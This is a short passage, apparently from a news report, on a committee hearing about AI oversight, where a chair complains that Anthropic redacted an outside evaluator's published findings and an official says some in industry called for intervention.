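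The arrangement works only if the people who decide see the evidence. When Burnham presented his principles, Byrne, who chairs the committee, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham said he had been talking to the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.
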